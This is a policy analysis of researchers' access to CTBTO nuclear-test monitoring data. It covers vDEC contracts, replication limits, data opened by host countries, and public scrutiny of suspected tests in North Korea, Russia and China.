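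This is a fairly mild form of prior review. The deadline is short, and the Secretariat cannot delay a paper by failing to answer. The procedures give it no explicit power to edit conclusions. No blocked paper is on record, although one would be hard to find.

"Scientific achievements" is a vague standard. A seismologist might use the data to argue that an explosion at an old test site was probably nuclear. That is a scientific finding, but it is close to the judgement that the treaty leaves to governments, so the Secretariat could plausibly object to it. The procedures do not explain what happens after an objection, set no deadline for resolving it and provide no appeal.

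If a researcher found that a group of stations was much less sensitive than the CTBTO had reported, the Secretariat would be reviewing a criticism of its own work. It might well act properly, but the researcher would know that the same organisation decides on future contracts. This could discourage blunt criticism even if nobody raised an objection.

The disclaimer already addresses the most obvious reason for the review, that readers might mistake an author's opinion for the Secretariat's. A review could still catch the accidental release of raw data, but for that the Secretariat would need to check only a paper's data, not its conclusions.

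### Sixty users

The CTBTO had 28 active vDEC contracts in December 2025, with 60 users in 13 countries. Each contract had about two users on average, out of a maximum of three. The table compares vDEC with access through governments, using the figures for authorised users from August 2025.

| | Through a government | Through vDEC |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | About 2,000 | 60 |
| Countries | 153 | 13 |
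| Limit on users | 28 per state (in about 2013) | 3 per contract |
| Data available | All | What the approved study needs |

For every vDEC user, about 33 people have access through a government, but this ratio understates the amount of research. Everyone who takes part in a vDEC study signs the contract, but probably only those who may request data count as users. Many authorised users are also scientists. The Secretariat also works directly with some universities. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2022), it collaborated with the University of Oldenburg in Germany on a system for detecting meteors in near real time.

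It is hard to tell whether use of vDEC is growing. The annual reports for 2019 and 2025 both mention "several new contracts" in almost identical sentences, and the 2019 report gives no total. CTBTO staff have compiled more detailed statistics for conferences. The abstract of *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science* (2018) describes a poster on how the contracts signed since 2011 were distributed by region and technology. In *CTBTO Virtual Data Exploitation Centre (VDEC) as a Way to Access Data*, Kusmierczyk-Michulec, Phiri and colleagues (2023) promised a statistical overview of all past and current applications. Neither abstract includes the numbers, and the annual reports do not count the papers resulting from the contracts.

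The annual reports do not give the number of refusals either. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said in September 2025 that it receives "many applications every year", according to The Astana Times' *Nuclear Test Ban Body Maintains Meaningful Engagement with Holdout States*. With only 28 contracts active, the Secretariat may be turning many applicants down, applicants may be giving up over the paperwork, or most contracts may be short. The CTBTO could settle the question by publishing the numbers of applications, approvals and refusals each year, without revealing any monitoring data.

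Complaints are also scarce. The seismologists' federation wrote repeatedly to complain about access before vDEC existed, but it asked for open data, which a separate contract for each study does not provide. Researchers who need open data may use other networks, in which case their dissatisfaction would not appear in the CTBTO's records.

### A meteor, a deep earthquake and a natural tracer

The infrasound stations have been useful in a dispute over a meteor that entered the atmosphere off Papua New Guinea on 8 January 2014. Siraj and Loeb argued that it came from outside the Solar System. They used a signal from a seismometer on Manus Island, about 86 kilometres from the reported fireball, to narrow its position to an area of about 16 square kilometres. An expedition then searched the seafloor and recovered tiny metal spheres, which its members attributed to the meteor.

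Fernando, Mialle and colleagues (2024) re-examined the evidence in *Seismic and acoustic signals from the 2014 'Interstellar Meteor'* and concluded that the Manus signal looked like passing traffic. A second supposed signal, from Coen in Australia, was indistinguishable from background noise. A seismometer at Port Moresby, closer to the fireball than Coen and in nearly the same direction, recorded nothing unusual.

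Fernando and colleagues then used data from three of the CTBTO's infrasound stations, in Palau and Australia, between 1,748 and 4,907 kilometres away. A meteor of this size is unlikely to show up on a seismometer more than about 200 kilometres away, but infrasound can carry for over 1,000. Each station is an array, so it shows the direction the sound came from, and directions from different stations should cross near the source. The best-fitting source location was about 170 kilometres from the reported fireball, and the team concluded that the metal spheres were almost certainly unrelated to the meteor.

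The infrasound location is approximate. A one-degree error in direction moves the estimate sideways by about 30 kilometres at the distance of the Palau station and 86 kilometres at the distance of the furthest station. The seismic evidence is stronger, because without the Manus signal there was little reason to search that part of the seafloor. The seismic recordings came from other networks, so critics can check this evidence without a vDEC contract.

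Earthquake research can make use of the network's long archive. *Spatio-temporal evolution of low-magnitude seismicity* (2026) describes a search for small earthquakes before the large one under the Sea of Okhotsk on 24 May 2013. The Reviewed Event Bulletin lists about 1,000 events deeper than 410 kilometres in the region between 2001 and 2025, but appears to become incomplete somewhere between magnitude 3.0 and 3.4. To find smaller events, the researchers used recordings of known earthquakes as templates and compared them with other stretches of data. If **x** is the list of numbers that make up the template and **y** is an equally long stretch of another recording, their similarity is:

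cos *θ* = (**x** · **y**) / (|**x**| |**y**|)

A value of 1 means the two signals have exactly the same shape, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. Because the formula divides by the size of both signals, the signal from a tiny earthquake can match that of a much larger one that started in nearly the same place. The method can therefore reveal events too weak for ordinary detection.

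The study also shows how research can go beyond the IDC's routine work. In treaty monitoring, only the primary seismic stations count towards deciding whether a possible event is statistically significant, while the auxiliary stations help locate and measure it. The researchers did not have to follow that rule, so they could weigh every station by its performance.

Radionuclide stations are useful to scientists partly because they measure natural radioactivity as well as fallout. Cosmic rays produce beryllium-7 high in the atmosphere, where it attaches to dust, and its concentration near the ground helps show when air has descended. *tvf-EMD based time series analysis of 7Be of the CTBTO-IMS network* (2018) uses surface temperatures and daily beryllium-7 measurements from 28 of the network's stations. The science is the same whether the measurements came through vDEC or a government.

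The analysis separates each station's record into fast and slow variations. In the basic version of the method, a computer draws one smooth curve through the peaks and another through the troughs, then subtracts the average of the two from the record, leaving the fastest variation. It removes this variation and repeats the process on the rest until only a long-term trend remains. The parts add up to the original record. The researchers can then test whether each part stands out from random noise, and whether a seasonal pattern in one place also appears elsewhere.

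This kind of work needs years of daily measurements from many places, which few other networks could supply. It may also have practical uses. Floyd said in 2025 that some of the CTBTO's data were helping to predict the start of monsoon rains. He did not say which, but beryllium-7 is plausible because monsoons change how air circulates between high and low altitudes.

Beryllium-7 also shows how broad the restrictions are. The contract protects beryllium-7 measurements in the same way as xenon measurements, although xenon might reveal something about a reactor, an isotope factory or a weapon and beryllium-7 does not.

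### Repeating someone else's analysis

Access through vDEC makes it harder for scientists to check each other's results. Fernando and colleagues say in their data statement that they cannot release the infrasound recordings and that anyone who wants them must get a separate vDEC contract. This restriction applied even though one of the team, Pierrick Mialle, works for the CTBTO.

A second team that wanted to repeat the infrasound analysis would have to belong to an organisation willing to sign the contract. It would have to persuade the Secretariat that checking an existing result was a viable project, request data from the same stations and hours, and then submit its own paper for review. The Secretariat would probably approve the request, although the conditions do not mention replication. It also employs one of the original authors, so a critic might reasonably dislike having to ask it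 for the data.

Results based on CTBTO data are still easier to reproduce than those in fields where the only copy of the data is on an author's computer. The CTBTO's archive covers about 30 years, and a second team with a contract should be able to get the same recordings, although obtaining permission takes weeks.

Journal referees are in a more difficult position because they often have only a few weeks to assess a paper, and the policy prohibits giving data to "third parties", with no exception for referees. A referee who suspected that the authors had mistaken noise for a signal would therefore have to rely on the figures in the paper. The authors could also struggle to answer a challenge years later, because their access ends with the contract.

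Researchers can reduce the problem by publishing intermediate results. If a paper lists the time and direction of each infrasound signal, readers can recalculate where the sound came from. But they cannot check whether the signals came from the meteor, and in this case that identification was the step most likely to go wrong. According to Fernando and colleagues, the earlier analysis had mistaken traffic for a meteor. They could show this because they had the seismic recording.

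Checking matters even more for the earthquake study. Its full title ends with the question "Is it an earthquake prediction case?", and seismologists are rightly sceptical of any suggestion that small tremors could have warned of a large earthquake. They would want to try other templates and thresholds, and to look for similar patterns in periods when no large earthquake followed. The paper directs readers to vDEC for the data, so each sceptical group would need a contract, perhaps for data from a much longer period than the original study covered.

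It is unclear which radionuclide data researchers may share. The raw data are gamma-ray spectra, so a table of daily beryllium-7 concentrations is arguably a processed result. But a complete table could also count as redistribution, or as more than the paper needs. It would help if the CTBTO issued a short note on which derived data authors may publish, and this would not require a new policy.

The restrictions are probably most damaging to machine learning research. Developers of detection software usually compare their programs on a shared set of examples, but vDEC users cannot publish one made from the network's recordings. Different groups may have data from different regions and years, so if one group reports that its program finds 90 per cent of events and another reports 80 per cent, the difference may come from the data and not the software. The CTBTO wants better detection programs,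 and it could address this problem by releasing one old, fixed set of seismic recordings for everyone to use.

### Researchers who cannot easily get a contract

Floyd says any researcher with a valid need can apply, but in practice people without an institution are at a disadvantage, including retired scientists, independent analysts and most journalists. A small institute may also have nobody willing to accept legal responsibility for confidential data. The phrase "as a general rule" leaves room for exceptions, but the CTBTO does not explain when it makes them.

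In 2015 the CTBTO hoped that researchers in countries that have not signed the treaty, such as India and Pakistan, would find partners through whom they could get some of the data, according to *Nuclear monitoring body urges scientists to use its data* (2015). This implies that institutes in those countries could not expect contracts of their own, although the published conditions do not exclude any country. A partner could not simply forward the data, because of the ban on redistribution, so the safest way would be for the Indian or Pakistani scientists to sign the contract as participants in the partner's study.

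India and Pakistan have about a fifth of the world's population, and India depends heavily on the monsoon. The CTBTO has tried to interest their scientists. Shortly before its 2015 conference began, nine people from India and 12 from Pakistan had registered, out of about 1,000 participants. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, had argued in an Indian newspaper that scientific cooperation could build trust and eventually bring India into the exchange of data. That hope seems reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with keeping the data as a reward for governments that sign the treaty.

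The application process also excludes some kinds of research. Scientists have to say in advance which data they need and why, so they cannot browse the archive for something unexpected, as the open website in Arlington allowed until 2000. A first response can take up to four weeks, which is too long for anyone studying an event that is still under way, such as an eruption or a reactor accident.

### What the CTBTO gets in return

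The CTBTO defends vDEC mainly on the grounds that it both gives researchers free access to unique data and improves test monitoring. Bell told Oleson that the sharing was not "some sort of altruism", because what looked like noise to him could be a signal to another scientist, and a better method of finding that signal could help the IDC look for smaller explosions. Kusmierczyk-Michulec and colleagues make the same argument about distinguishing explosions from other sounds. Zerbo, quoted by IPS, said that contact with outside scientists helps the organisation keep up with new developments.

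There is good evidence that outside expertise can help. A team led by Erik Sudderth, a computer scientist at Brown University, developed a machine-learning system called VISA for finding events in the network's data. NDTV's *New software being used to detect nuclear tests* reported that it could reduce missed events by 60 per cent compared with the original software. The IDC's NET-VISA program came out of this work.

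The improvement in daily use was smaller at first. The CTBTO began showing NET-VISA's results to analysts in 2018 and reported that this had improved the rate of missed events by about 10 per cent. The two figures measure different things, because analysts were already finding many of the events that the old software missed. The lower figure better indicates how much the program initially improved the finished bulletin.

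Research and monitoring also both use template matching. The IDC is preparing software that compares new events with earlier ones, much as the Sea of Okhotsk study did. It will be used when a member state asks for expert analysis of a particular event. Researchers who test the method on thousands of small earthquakes can help show when it works and when it produces false matches.

Fireballs are useful for testing the infrasound stations because cameras can independently record a fireball's time and path. *Cross-Validation of Infrasound Detections and Fireball Observations from the Global Fireball Observatory* (2026) compares the infrasound and camera evidence. Its contributors include an employee of Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US nuclear security agency, so the same people sometimes study meteors and monitor explosions.

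These benefits are a good reason to give scientists access, but they do not justify the contract's restrictions. CTBTO staff write in *Civil and Scientific applications of CTBTO infrasound technology* that independent evaluation improves the quality of the data, as the US National Research Council had argued in 1997. Such evaluation would probably find more errors if more people could do it and compare their results on the same recordings. The restrictions need a separate justification, such as protecting an isotope factory's business or respecting a host state's wishes, and neither the policy nor the vDEC page gives one for most of the data in these studies.

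## Monitoring data published by host countries and other centres

When the CTBTO did not answer their letters, seismologists began asking host countries for recordings directly, which worked better. The access rules limit what the CTBTO may release, but several governments publish recordings from their own monitoring stations in open archives. Other institutions publish summaries and event lists based on the restricted data. Outsiders can get a good deal of seismic and underwater data from these sources, but only limited infrasound data and very little radioactivity data.

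### Underwater sound without a contract

In *The Hydroacoustic Network of the CTBT International Monitoring System* (2022), the seismologist Steven Gibbons identified which of the 11 hydroacoustic stations outsiders could use. He had to combine information from several websites because the CTBTO's station map does not provide enough.

Under the treaty, hosts own the stations, and Gibbons treats the recordings as theirs too. Australia, Britain and the United States have acted on that view. Since December 2014, they have released data from all their hydroacoustic stations, mostly through IRIS, an American archive of earthquake recordings that is now part of EarthScope. The table shows the situation when Gibbons checked in early 2022.

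| Station | Host | Instruments | Public access | Public substitute nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Leeuwin | Australia | Hydrophones | Open | Not needed |
| Diego Garcia | Britain | Hydrophones | Open | Not needed |
| Ascension | Britain | Hydrophones | Open | Not needed |
| Tristan da Cunha | Britain | Seismometers | Open | Not needed |
| Wake Island | United States | Hydrophones | Open | Not needed |
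| Juan Fernández Islands | Chile | Hydrophones | Closed | Seismometer, a rough guide only |
| Crozet Islands | France | Hydrophones | Closed | Seismometer, a rough guide only |
| Guadeloupe | France | Seismometers | Closed | Nearly identical |
| Haida Gwaii | Canada | Seismometers | Closed | Nearly identical |
| Socorro | Mexico | Seismometers | Closed | None known |
| Flores | Portugal | Seismometers | Closed | None known |

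In Guadeloupe and Haida Gwaii, public seismometers stand very close to the ones whose data are restricted. Gibbons expects the recordings to be almost the same once a researcher corrects for differences between the instruments, so the restrictions at these two stations withhold very little information. The substitutes for the Chilean and French hydrophones are much poorer. A seismometer on land detects only what is left of a sound wave after it strikes the shore, and a single instrument gives a poor estimate of the wave's direction. A researcher can at least use its recordings to judge whether the hydrophone data are worth requesting from the CTBTO.

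The open hydrophones are easy to use. Gibbons gives 13 lines of code that download and plot ten minutes of sound from Wake Island. Free software can then work out where a signal came from and whether it travelled through water or rock. The hydrophones stand in triangles with sides of about 2 kilometres. Sound travels through the sea at about 1.5 kilometres a second, so it can take 1.3 seconds to get from one hydrophone to the next. A seismic wave from a distant earthquake crosses the triangle about ten times as fast.

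Gibbons shows the difference with a magnitude 7.3 earthquake in Indonesia, about 6,000 kilometres from Diego Garcia. The first seismic wave arrived after nine and a half minutes. The sound in the water was strongest more than an hour after the earthquake, at about 4,000 seconds (6,000 km ÷ 1.5 km/s).

vDEC supplies only archived data, and Hupe, Ceranna and colleagues (2022), in *International Monitoring System infrasound data products for atmospheric studies and civilian applications*, put the delay for raw recordings at three months. With the open hydrophones, by contrast, anyone can run a program that searches for signals almost as they arrive. Other scientists can also repeat the work without a contract, whereas the need for one is a serious obstacle to repeating vDEC studies.

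Any of the three governments could end this access at any time. Recordings from before December 2014 seem to have stayed closed, since Gibbons recommends nearby seismometers as a substitute for those years. Researchers also still use vDEC for hydrophone data. *Vertical-slice ocean tomography with seismic waves* (2023) uses seismic recordings downloaded freely from IRIS and hydrophone recordings obtained by signing a confidentiality agreement.

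### How many seismic and infrasound stations are open?

Nobody seems to keep a full count of the stations whose data is open. IRIS files many of the monitoring network's recordings under the label "IM", but counting the stations under that label is unreliable. According to the FDSN's *International Miscellaneous Stations*, the label is for international networks that have not applied for their own code. Gibbons warns that a station can appear under "IM" without its data being open, and the Cape Leeuwin hydrophones moved from "IM" to an Australian code in 2019.

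The largest counted group of open seismic stations belongs to the Global Seismographic Network, which is mainly American-funded and has about 150 stations with free, real-time data. Nearly 30 of its stations send data directly to the IDC, according to EarthScope's *Global Seismographic Network*.

NORSAR, which runs Norway's monitoring stations, wrote in 2015 that its own data were "freely available to the seismological community". They include recordings from its NOA array in southern Norway, the largest seismic array in the treaty's network, which has 42 seismometers spread over an area 60 kilometres across. However, *UiB-NORSAR EIDA Node* explains that researchers needed non-standard tools to get much of the country's seismic data until Norway set up a new archive. Michálek (2022) reported in *Ocean Data Dojo* that the Norwegian archive had 338 stations, of which 259 were open to the public.

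The United States has also opened access to data from stations with a military history. In the 1990s, the US Air Force's network for detecting nuclear tests was almost entirely closed to outsiders. IRIS now holds data going back to 1998 from stations contributed by the Air Force centre responsible for that work. These include arrays in Alaska, Wyoming, Texas and Nevada, all primary stations in the treaty's network.

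Together, the Global Seismographic Network stations, the four in Norway and these four American arrays make at least 35 open seismic stations, more than a fifth of the 155 that the CTBTO has certified. The total is probably higher, because other countries also publish seismic data. Each array also adds more than a single seismic station would, because arrays are more sensitive (CTBTO, 2022).

It is less clear whether infrasound data are open. American stations such as the one in Fairbanks, Alaska, carry the IM label, according to WATC's *I53US*, but the label does not prove that their data are open. Australia, Britain and the United States hosted 16 of the 53 infrasound stations certified by the end of 2020. If all three governments treated infrasound as they treat underwater sound, data from about 30 per cent of the stations would be open.

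*Cross-Validation of Infrasound Detections and Fireball Observations from the Global Fireball Observatory* used vDEC data from one station in Western Australia and another in California. The study first looked at fireballs within 200 kilometres of a station, then extended the search to 500 kilometres when the early results were promising. Scientists often change their plans like this, and an open archive lets them do so without asking permission.

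### Germany's summaries of the infrasound data

Germany's geological survey, BGR, publishes information from every certified infrasound station, whichever country hosts it. It receives all the recordings because it runs the German National Data Centre. Hupe and colleagues reprocessed the data from 2003 to 2020 and released four sets of summaries covering all 53 stations, including four in Russia. Anyone can download the summaries and reuse them with credit.

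Each infrasound station has at least four pressure sensors. BGR's software compares their recordings to find waves that crossed the whole station and to calculate the direction they came from. The summaries give the dominant signals in successive periods of 5, 15 or 30 minutes, depending on the frequency. The lowest frequencies include sound that originates around mountains, the middle ones are mostly sound from ocean waves, and the highest include sound from surf and from short events such as explosions.

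The compressed summaries leave out nearly all the detail. All 18 years of them take up about 2.4 gigabytes, slightly less than the 2.5 gigabytes or so that the 53 stations would record in a single day with every sensor working (about 615 million samples at four bytes each). Researchers can use the summaries to test models of high-altitude winds, but not to re-examine the shape of a suspicious signal. A brief explosion may not appear if a stronger source dominated the same time period and frequency range.

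BGR planned to publish updates with a delay of at least three months, to match the delay for vDEC data. The first release, in 2021, covered data up to the end of 2020. BGR has since extended the series to 2022, according to *IMS infrasound data products for atmospheric studies and civilian applications*. Hupe and colleagues accept that warnings of volcanic eruptions would need data in near real time.

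The German release is a useful precedent because it did not depend on each host publishing its own data. Pierrick Mialle of the IDC co-authored it, so the CTBTO evidently knew about it, and no host is on record as objecting. The release also weakens the argument that outsiders must not learn about faults at the stations, because its summaries include a measure of data quality that Hupe and colleagues recommend for spotting temporary problems.

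### Event locations in the public earthquake bulletin

The Reviewed Event Bulletin reaches the public through the International Seismological Centre (ISC) in Britain, and *Waveform cross correlation applied to earthquakes in the Atlantic Ocean* (2013) describes it as available to seismologists there. This goes well beyond the single release of old bulletin data in 2002.

Anyone can search the ISC's bulletin online or download it, and compare the IDC's location for an earthquake with those of other agencies. The bulletin contains numbers rather than recordings, but the numbers can be quite detailed. Gibbons notes that the public entry for North Korea's 2017 nuclear test includes arrival times from three of the Wake Island hydrophones, which the ISC used to help locate the explosion.

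The main drawback is delay. Member states get the Reviewed Event Bulletin within two days, according to the CTBTO. The International Seismological Centre typically finishes its checked bulletin about 24 months after the events, and in August 2026 the checked entries ran to the start of August 2024. Unchecked entries run up to the present, but it is unclear how soon the IDC's locations appear among them.

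The ISC also runs a faster and more convenient service for governments, the *CTBTO Link to the ISC Database*, which it says is "only available to States Parties of the CTBT". The treaty is not in force, so this presumably means the signatories. According to Storchak and Gallacher's *CTBTO Link to the ISC Database*, users enter through the CTBTO's login portal. They get the Reviewed Event Bulletin in the same format as the ISC's own bulletin, along with tools for comparing how different agencies locate and measure earthquakes in a region.

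Much of what is behind the login is also public, including the main ISC bulletin. The tools save time, but a competent seismologist could use the public data to make many of the same comparisons for older earthquakes. The governments' service also depends on outsiders sharing their own data, since about 150 agencies in some 100 countries send readings to the ISC. National Data Centres can check the IDC's work against these civilian readings as soon as they log in, but many of the civilians who supplied the readings have to wait for the IDC's data.

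### Why radioactivity data have few substitutes

Seismologists had thousands of instruments of their own before the treaty existed, and seismometers bought to study earthquakes also record explosions. Most public radiation monitors show whether local radiation might be dangerous, whereas the CTBTO's monitors have to identify faint traces of particular substances.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs a public online map with hourly readings from about 5,500 stations across Europe, going back up to 35 days. France's stations take a reading every ten minutes, according to mesure-radioactivite.fr's *Other Data Sources*. But these are dose rates, which combine all the gamma radiation at a site into one number, so they do not show whether it came from rock, a reactor or a bomb.

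Dose rates are also too crude to reveal a faint plume. Britain publishes hourly readings from 96 monitors, and DESNZ's *Ambient gamma radiation dose rates across the UK* gives the normal range as roughly 0.5 to 1.0 millisieverts a year. That is about 57 to 114 nanosieverts an hour. Such variation would hide a trace of xenon that would stand out in a CTBTO detector's readings.

Some public sources identify specific radioactive substances. Sangiorgi, Hernández-Ceballos and colleagues published measurements of airborne ruthenium-106 after a 2017 release that spread across Europe. Canada publishes data from a network that measures the public's radiation dose from three gases, including xenon-133 and xenon-135, and *2025 Dose Data from the Fixed Point Surveillance Network* lists quarterly updates. The CTBTO's gas detectors also measure these two forms of xenon. However, a national network designed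 to protect public health is unlikely to match their sensitivity, and it cannot replace stations in other parts of the world.

Host countries could fill some of the gap. NORSAR is responsible for a radionuclide station on Spitsbergen as well as seismic and infrasound stations, but it addressed its promise of free data to seismologists. Austria and others published radionuclide results during the Fukushima accident, but no institute appears to offer a regular worldwide summary of radionuclide data like BGR's for infrasound. Releasing one after a delay of several months would be technically possible, but companies that make medical isotopes might object to it more strongly than anyone would object to infrasound data on ocean waves.

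The European map weakens the argument that radiation data should be kept secret because the public would misread it. The Joint Research Centre warns visitors that most of the measurements are unvalidated and that rain, snow or a faulty instrument can make them look high. It also tells them not to act on the data without consulting the provider. European authorities have evidently decided that a clear warning is a better way to deal with possible confusion than closing the map.

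### Where the gaps are

A few governments control most of the open stations, so the gaps in access depend more on national policy than on how sensitive the data are. Outsiders have no direct access to the hydrophones in the south-eastern Pacific or the far south of the Indian Ocean, or to the shore stations off western Mexico and in the Azores. Underwater sound travels so far that open hydrophones may still record a loud event in these areas, but islands and shallow water block many of the paths.

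African and South American countries hosted 16 of the 53 infrasound stations in 2020, as many as Australia, Britain and the United States together. BGR's summaries cover all of them, but a researcher who wants the recordings will probably need vDEC. Woodward and Hafner (2021) pointed out in *The Value of Open Data from Globally Distributed Geophysical Instrumentation Networks* that the treaty's network can supply data for regions that have no other source, and access matters most there. They worked for IRIS, which had an obvious interest in open data, but they gave good examples of its uses. Scientists have used open seismic networks to study landslides, glaciers and wildfires, which the networks were not designed for.

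The open stations weaken the military case for closing the rest. Australia, Britain and the United States all have submarines, yet they have published hydrophone recordings in near real time, even from Diego Garcia, which has a major military base. If the recordings endangered their submarines, these governments would probably not have released them.

Each of these governments examined its own risks, and Chile or France might reach a different conclusion about its own waters. This is a good reason to let hosts keep individual stations closed, but it does not justify closing every station by default. It also does not explain the closure in Guadeloupe, where a public seismometer provides nearly the same recording.

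Some stations' data may be closed only because nobody has arranged to open it. Norway favoured open data for years before much of its archive became easy to use, and a poorer country might have no suitable archive. A host's failure to publish is therefore weak evidence that it objects to publication. The CTBTO could ask hosts whether they object. Under its tsunami agreements, a host can already authorise in advance the release of data from its auxiliary seismic stations, and the member states could agree to a similar form for public release.

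## Suspected nuclear tests and the public's ability to check official claims

Open stations and second-hand summaries meet many researchers' needs but may not be enough to check one government's claim that another has tested a nuclear weapon. Outsiders could easily confirm North Korea's tests. In 2019 they learned from a newspaper that Russian monitoring stations had stopped sending data after an accident. A dispute began in February 2026 over an alleged Chinese test in June 2020, and nearly all the public evidence comes from one station in Kazakhstan.

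### North Korea's tests

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 and announced all of them. Each time, the CTBTO sent automatic results to member states and made a public statement the same day. In its statements on the later tests, it described an "unusual seismic event", compared it with earlier ones at the same place and left it to governments to judge whether it was nuclear. More than 100 of the network's facilities detected the last test within hours on 3 September 2017, according to the CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026).

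Outsiders could confirm these events without the CTBTO's recordings. The US Geological Survey published its own location for the 2017 test and a magnitude of 6.3. The Global Seismographic Network has an open station at Mudanjiang in north-east China, only about 370 kilometres from the test site. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so it produces strong compressional waves and relatively weak shear waves, in which the ground moves from side to side. Earthquakes usually produce stronger shear waves because rock slides along a fault. Seismologists could also compare each new recording with those of North Korea's previous tests.

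Seismic data alone could not prove that the explosions were nuclear. The 2017 explosion was so large that this was hardly in doubt, but the first test was smaller than one kilotonne, so it was reasonable to question whether it was nuclear. In April 2013 the CTBTO announced stronger evidence that that year's test was nuclear. Its station at Takasaki had detected xenon, 55 days after the explosion. The public had no way to check the announcement.

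A dispute over suspected North Korean tests in 2010 shows how much this difference matters. Lars-Erik De Geer, the Swedish researcher who had called for open data after Fukushima, argued in 2012 that traces of xenon and other radioactive substances in the region pointed to small, unannounced tests in April and May 2010. Seismologists at Columbia University searched public recordings, including those from Mudanjiang, and found no sign of an explosion. Two other researchers then reported a tiny event on 12 May and thought it was a test. The Columbia group re-examined it and concluded that it was an earthquake.

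The seismic debate worked as science should, with rival groups examining the same small event. The radioactivity evidence was harder for outsiders to re-examine because much of it came from the CTBTO's restricted stations.

### The stations that went silent in 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. The CTBTO said that four of its stations, three seismic and one infrasound, had recorded an event coinciding with the explosion. Its radionuclide stations might have shown what kind of nuclear material was involved.

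Two of those stations, at Dubna near Moscow and at Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August. Two more, at Zalesovo in Siberia and Bilibino in the far north-east, stopped on 13 August. Any government analyst who looked for the data would have noticed the gaps. The public learned about the first two on 18 August, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. The CTBTO then confirmed the other two to journalists.

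The CTBTO said the operators at Dubna and Kirov had reported communication and network problems. Lassina Zerbo, its head at the time, posted an animated forecast of where a plume from the explosion might have gone. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, replied that the accident was outside the CTBTO's remit and that countries supplied their data voluntarily. By 20 August Zalesovo and Bilibino were sending data again, including some of what was missing, and Zerbo praised Russia's cooperation.

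The timing was suspicious, but the public record does not show whether anyone switched the stations off on purpose. If each of the treaty's eight radionuclide stations in Russia failed independently on 4 per cent of days, in line with the network's average for particle data in 2024, at least four would fail on the same day about once in 6,000 days. But stations in one country may share equipment, suppliers and communication links, so their failures may not be independent. Bilibino is also more than 4,500 kilometres from Nyonoksa, which makes it an odd station to shut down if the aim was to hide a fresh plume.

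Other evidence did little to settle what had happened. Norway found a trace of radioactive iodine near its border with Russia but could not link it to the explosion. Rosatom said its employees had been working on an isotope power source for a liquid-fuelled engine. In October Thomas DiNanno, the American official who would also make the accusation against China in 2026, told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The public could not examine the filters to check either government's account.

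China's stations have prompted a similar dispute. In April 2020 the US State Department accused China of blocking data from them. The CTBTO confirmed a gap only after this accusation, when it said that the stations had sent data continuously since the end of August 2019, following an interruption that began in 2018.

The CTBTO could avoid this by publishing a list of the stations that are sending data, much as the prototype data centre in Arlington did with its online map. Even if member states had delayed the list by a week for security, the public would have learned about Dubna and Kirov sooner.

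### The American accusation against China

DiNanno, by then an under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026 that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden it by "decoupling", setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy enters the surrounding rock. An American report in 2019 had said only that China "probably" carried out nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes the speech as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory.

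Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the evidence on 17 February. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Universal Time. Yeaw placed the event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). In a speech in Geneva, he more cautiously called it "a probable explosion", according to WTOP.

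Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station as PS23. This array of seismometers at Makanchi is one of the treaty's primary stations, so the United States had built its public case on data that every member state could already get. Yeaw would not say whether the United States also had secret intelligence.

A magnitude of 2.75 is tiny. NORSAR estimated the size at 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, according to JIIA. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis by the German research institute SWP, gives the State Department's estimate as 10 tonnes. But these figures assume that the explosive was in close contact with the rock. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences on how much decoupling reduces an explosion's apparent size. The greatest recorded reduction was a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and the report expected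 a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock. The table multiplies the apparent sizes by these factors.

| Apparent size (tonnes of TNT) | True size, cavity in hard rock | True size, cavity in salt |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60–120 | Up to 210 |
| 10 | 200–400 | Up to 700 |
| 15 | 300–600 | Up to 1,050 |

It is uncertain which column would apply. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, call the area suitable for decoupling because the site is built into a salt lake. Liang points out that China's past tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock.

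SWP argues that a true size of 200 to 400 tonnes strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments are smaller. This argument is close to circular, because the signal implies hundreds of tonnes only if China used a cavity, which the signal does not establish. About 10 tonnes of ordinary explosive without a cavity would be enough to produce the signal, and so would a small earthquake.

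### The CTBTO's two statements

In October 2025, after President Trump announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing, Floyd promised in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2025) that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". In his reply to DiNanno three months later, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), he no longer promised this for explosions below about 500 tonnes, but he said the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time in question.

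China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said on 11 February that Floyd's statement "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). The statement did not prove this, because the network could have missed a small test. But the mistake was easy to make, since Floyd had also said that more detailed analyses had not changed the finding.

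Six days later, Floyd disclosed the two very small events at 09:18 and said their cause was uncertain. This is hard to reconcile with his first statement, because if the cause is unknown, no one can say the events were inconsistent with a nuclear test.

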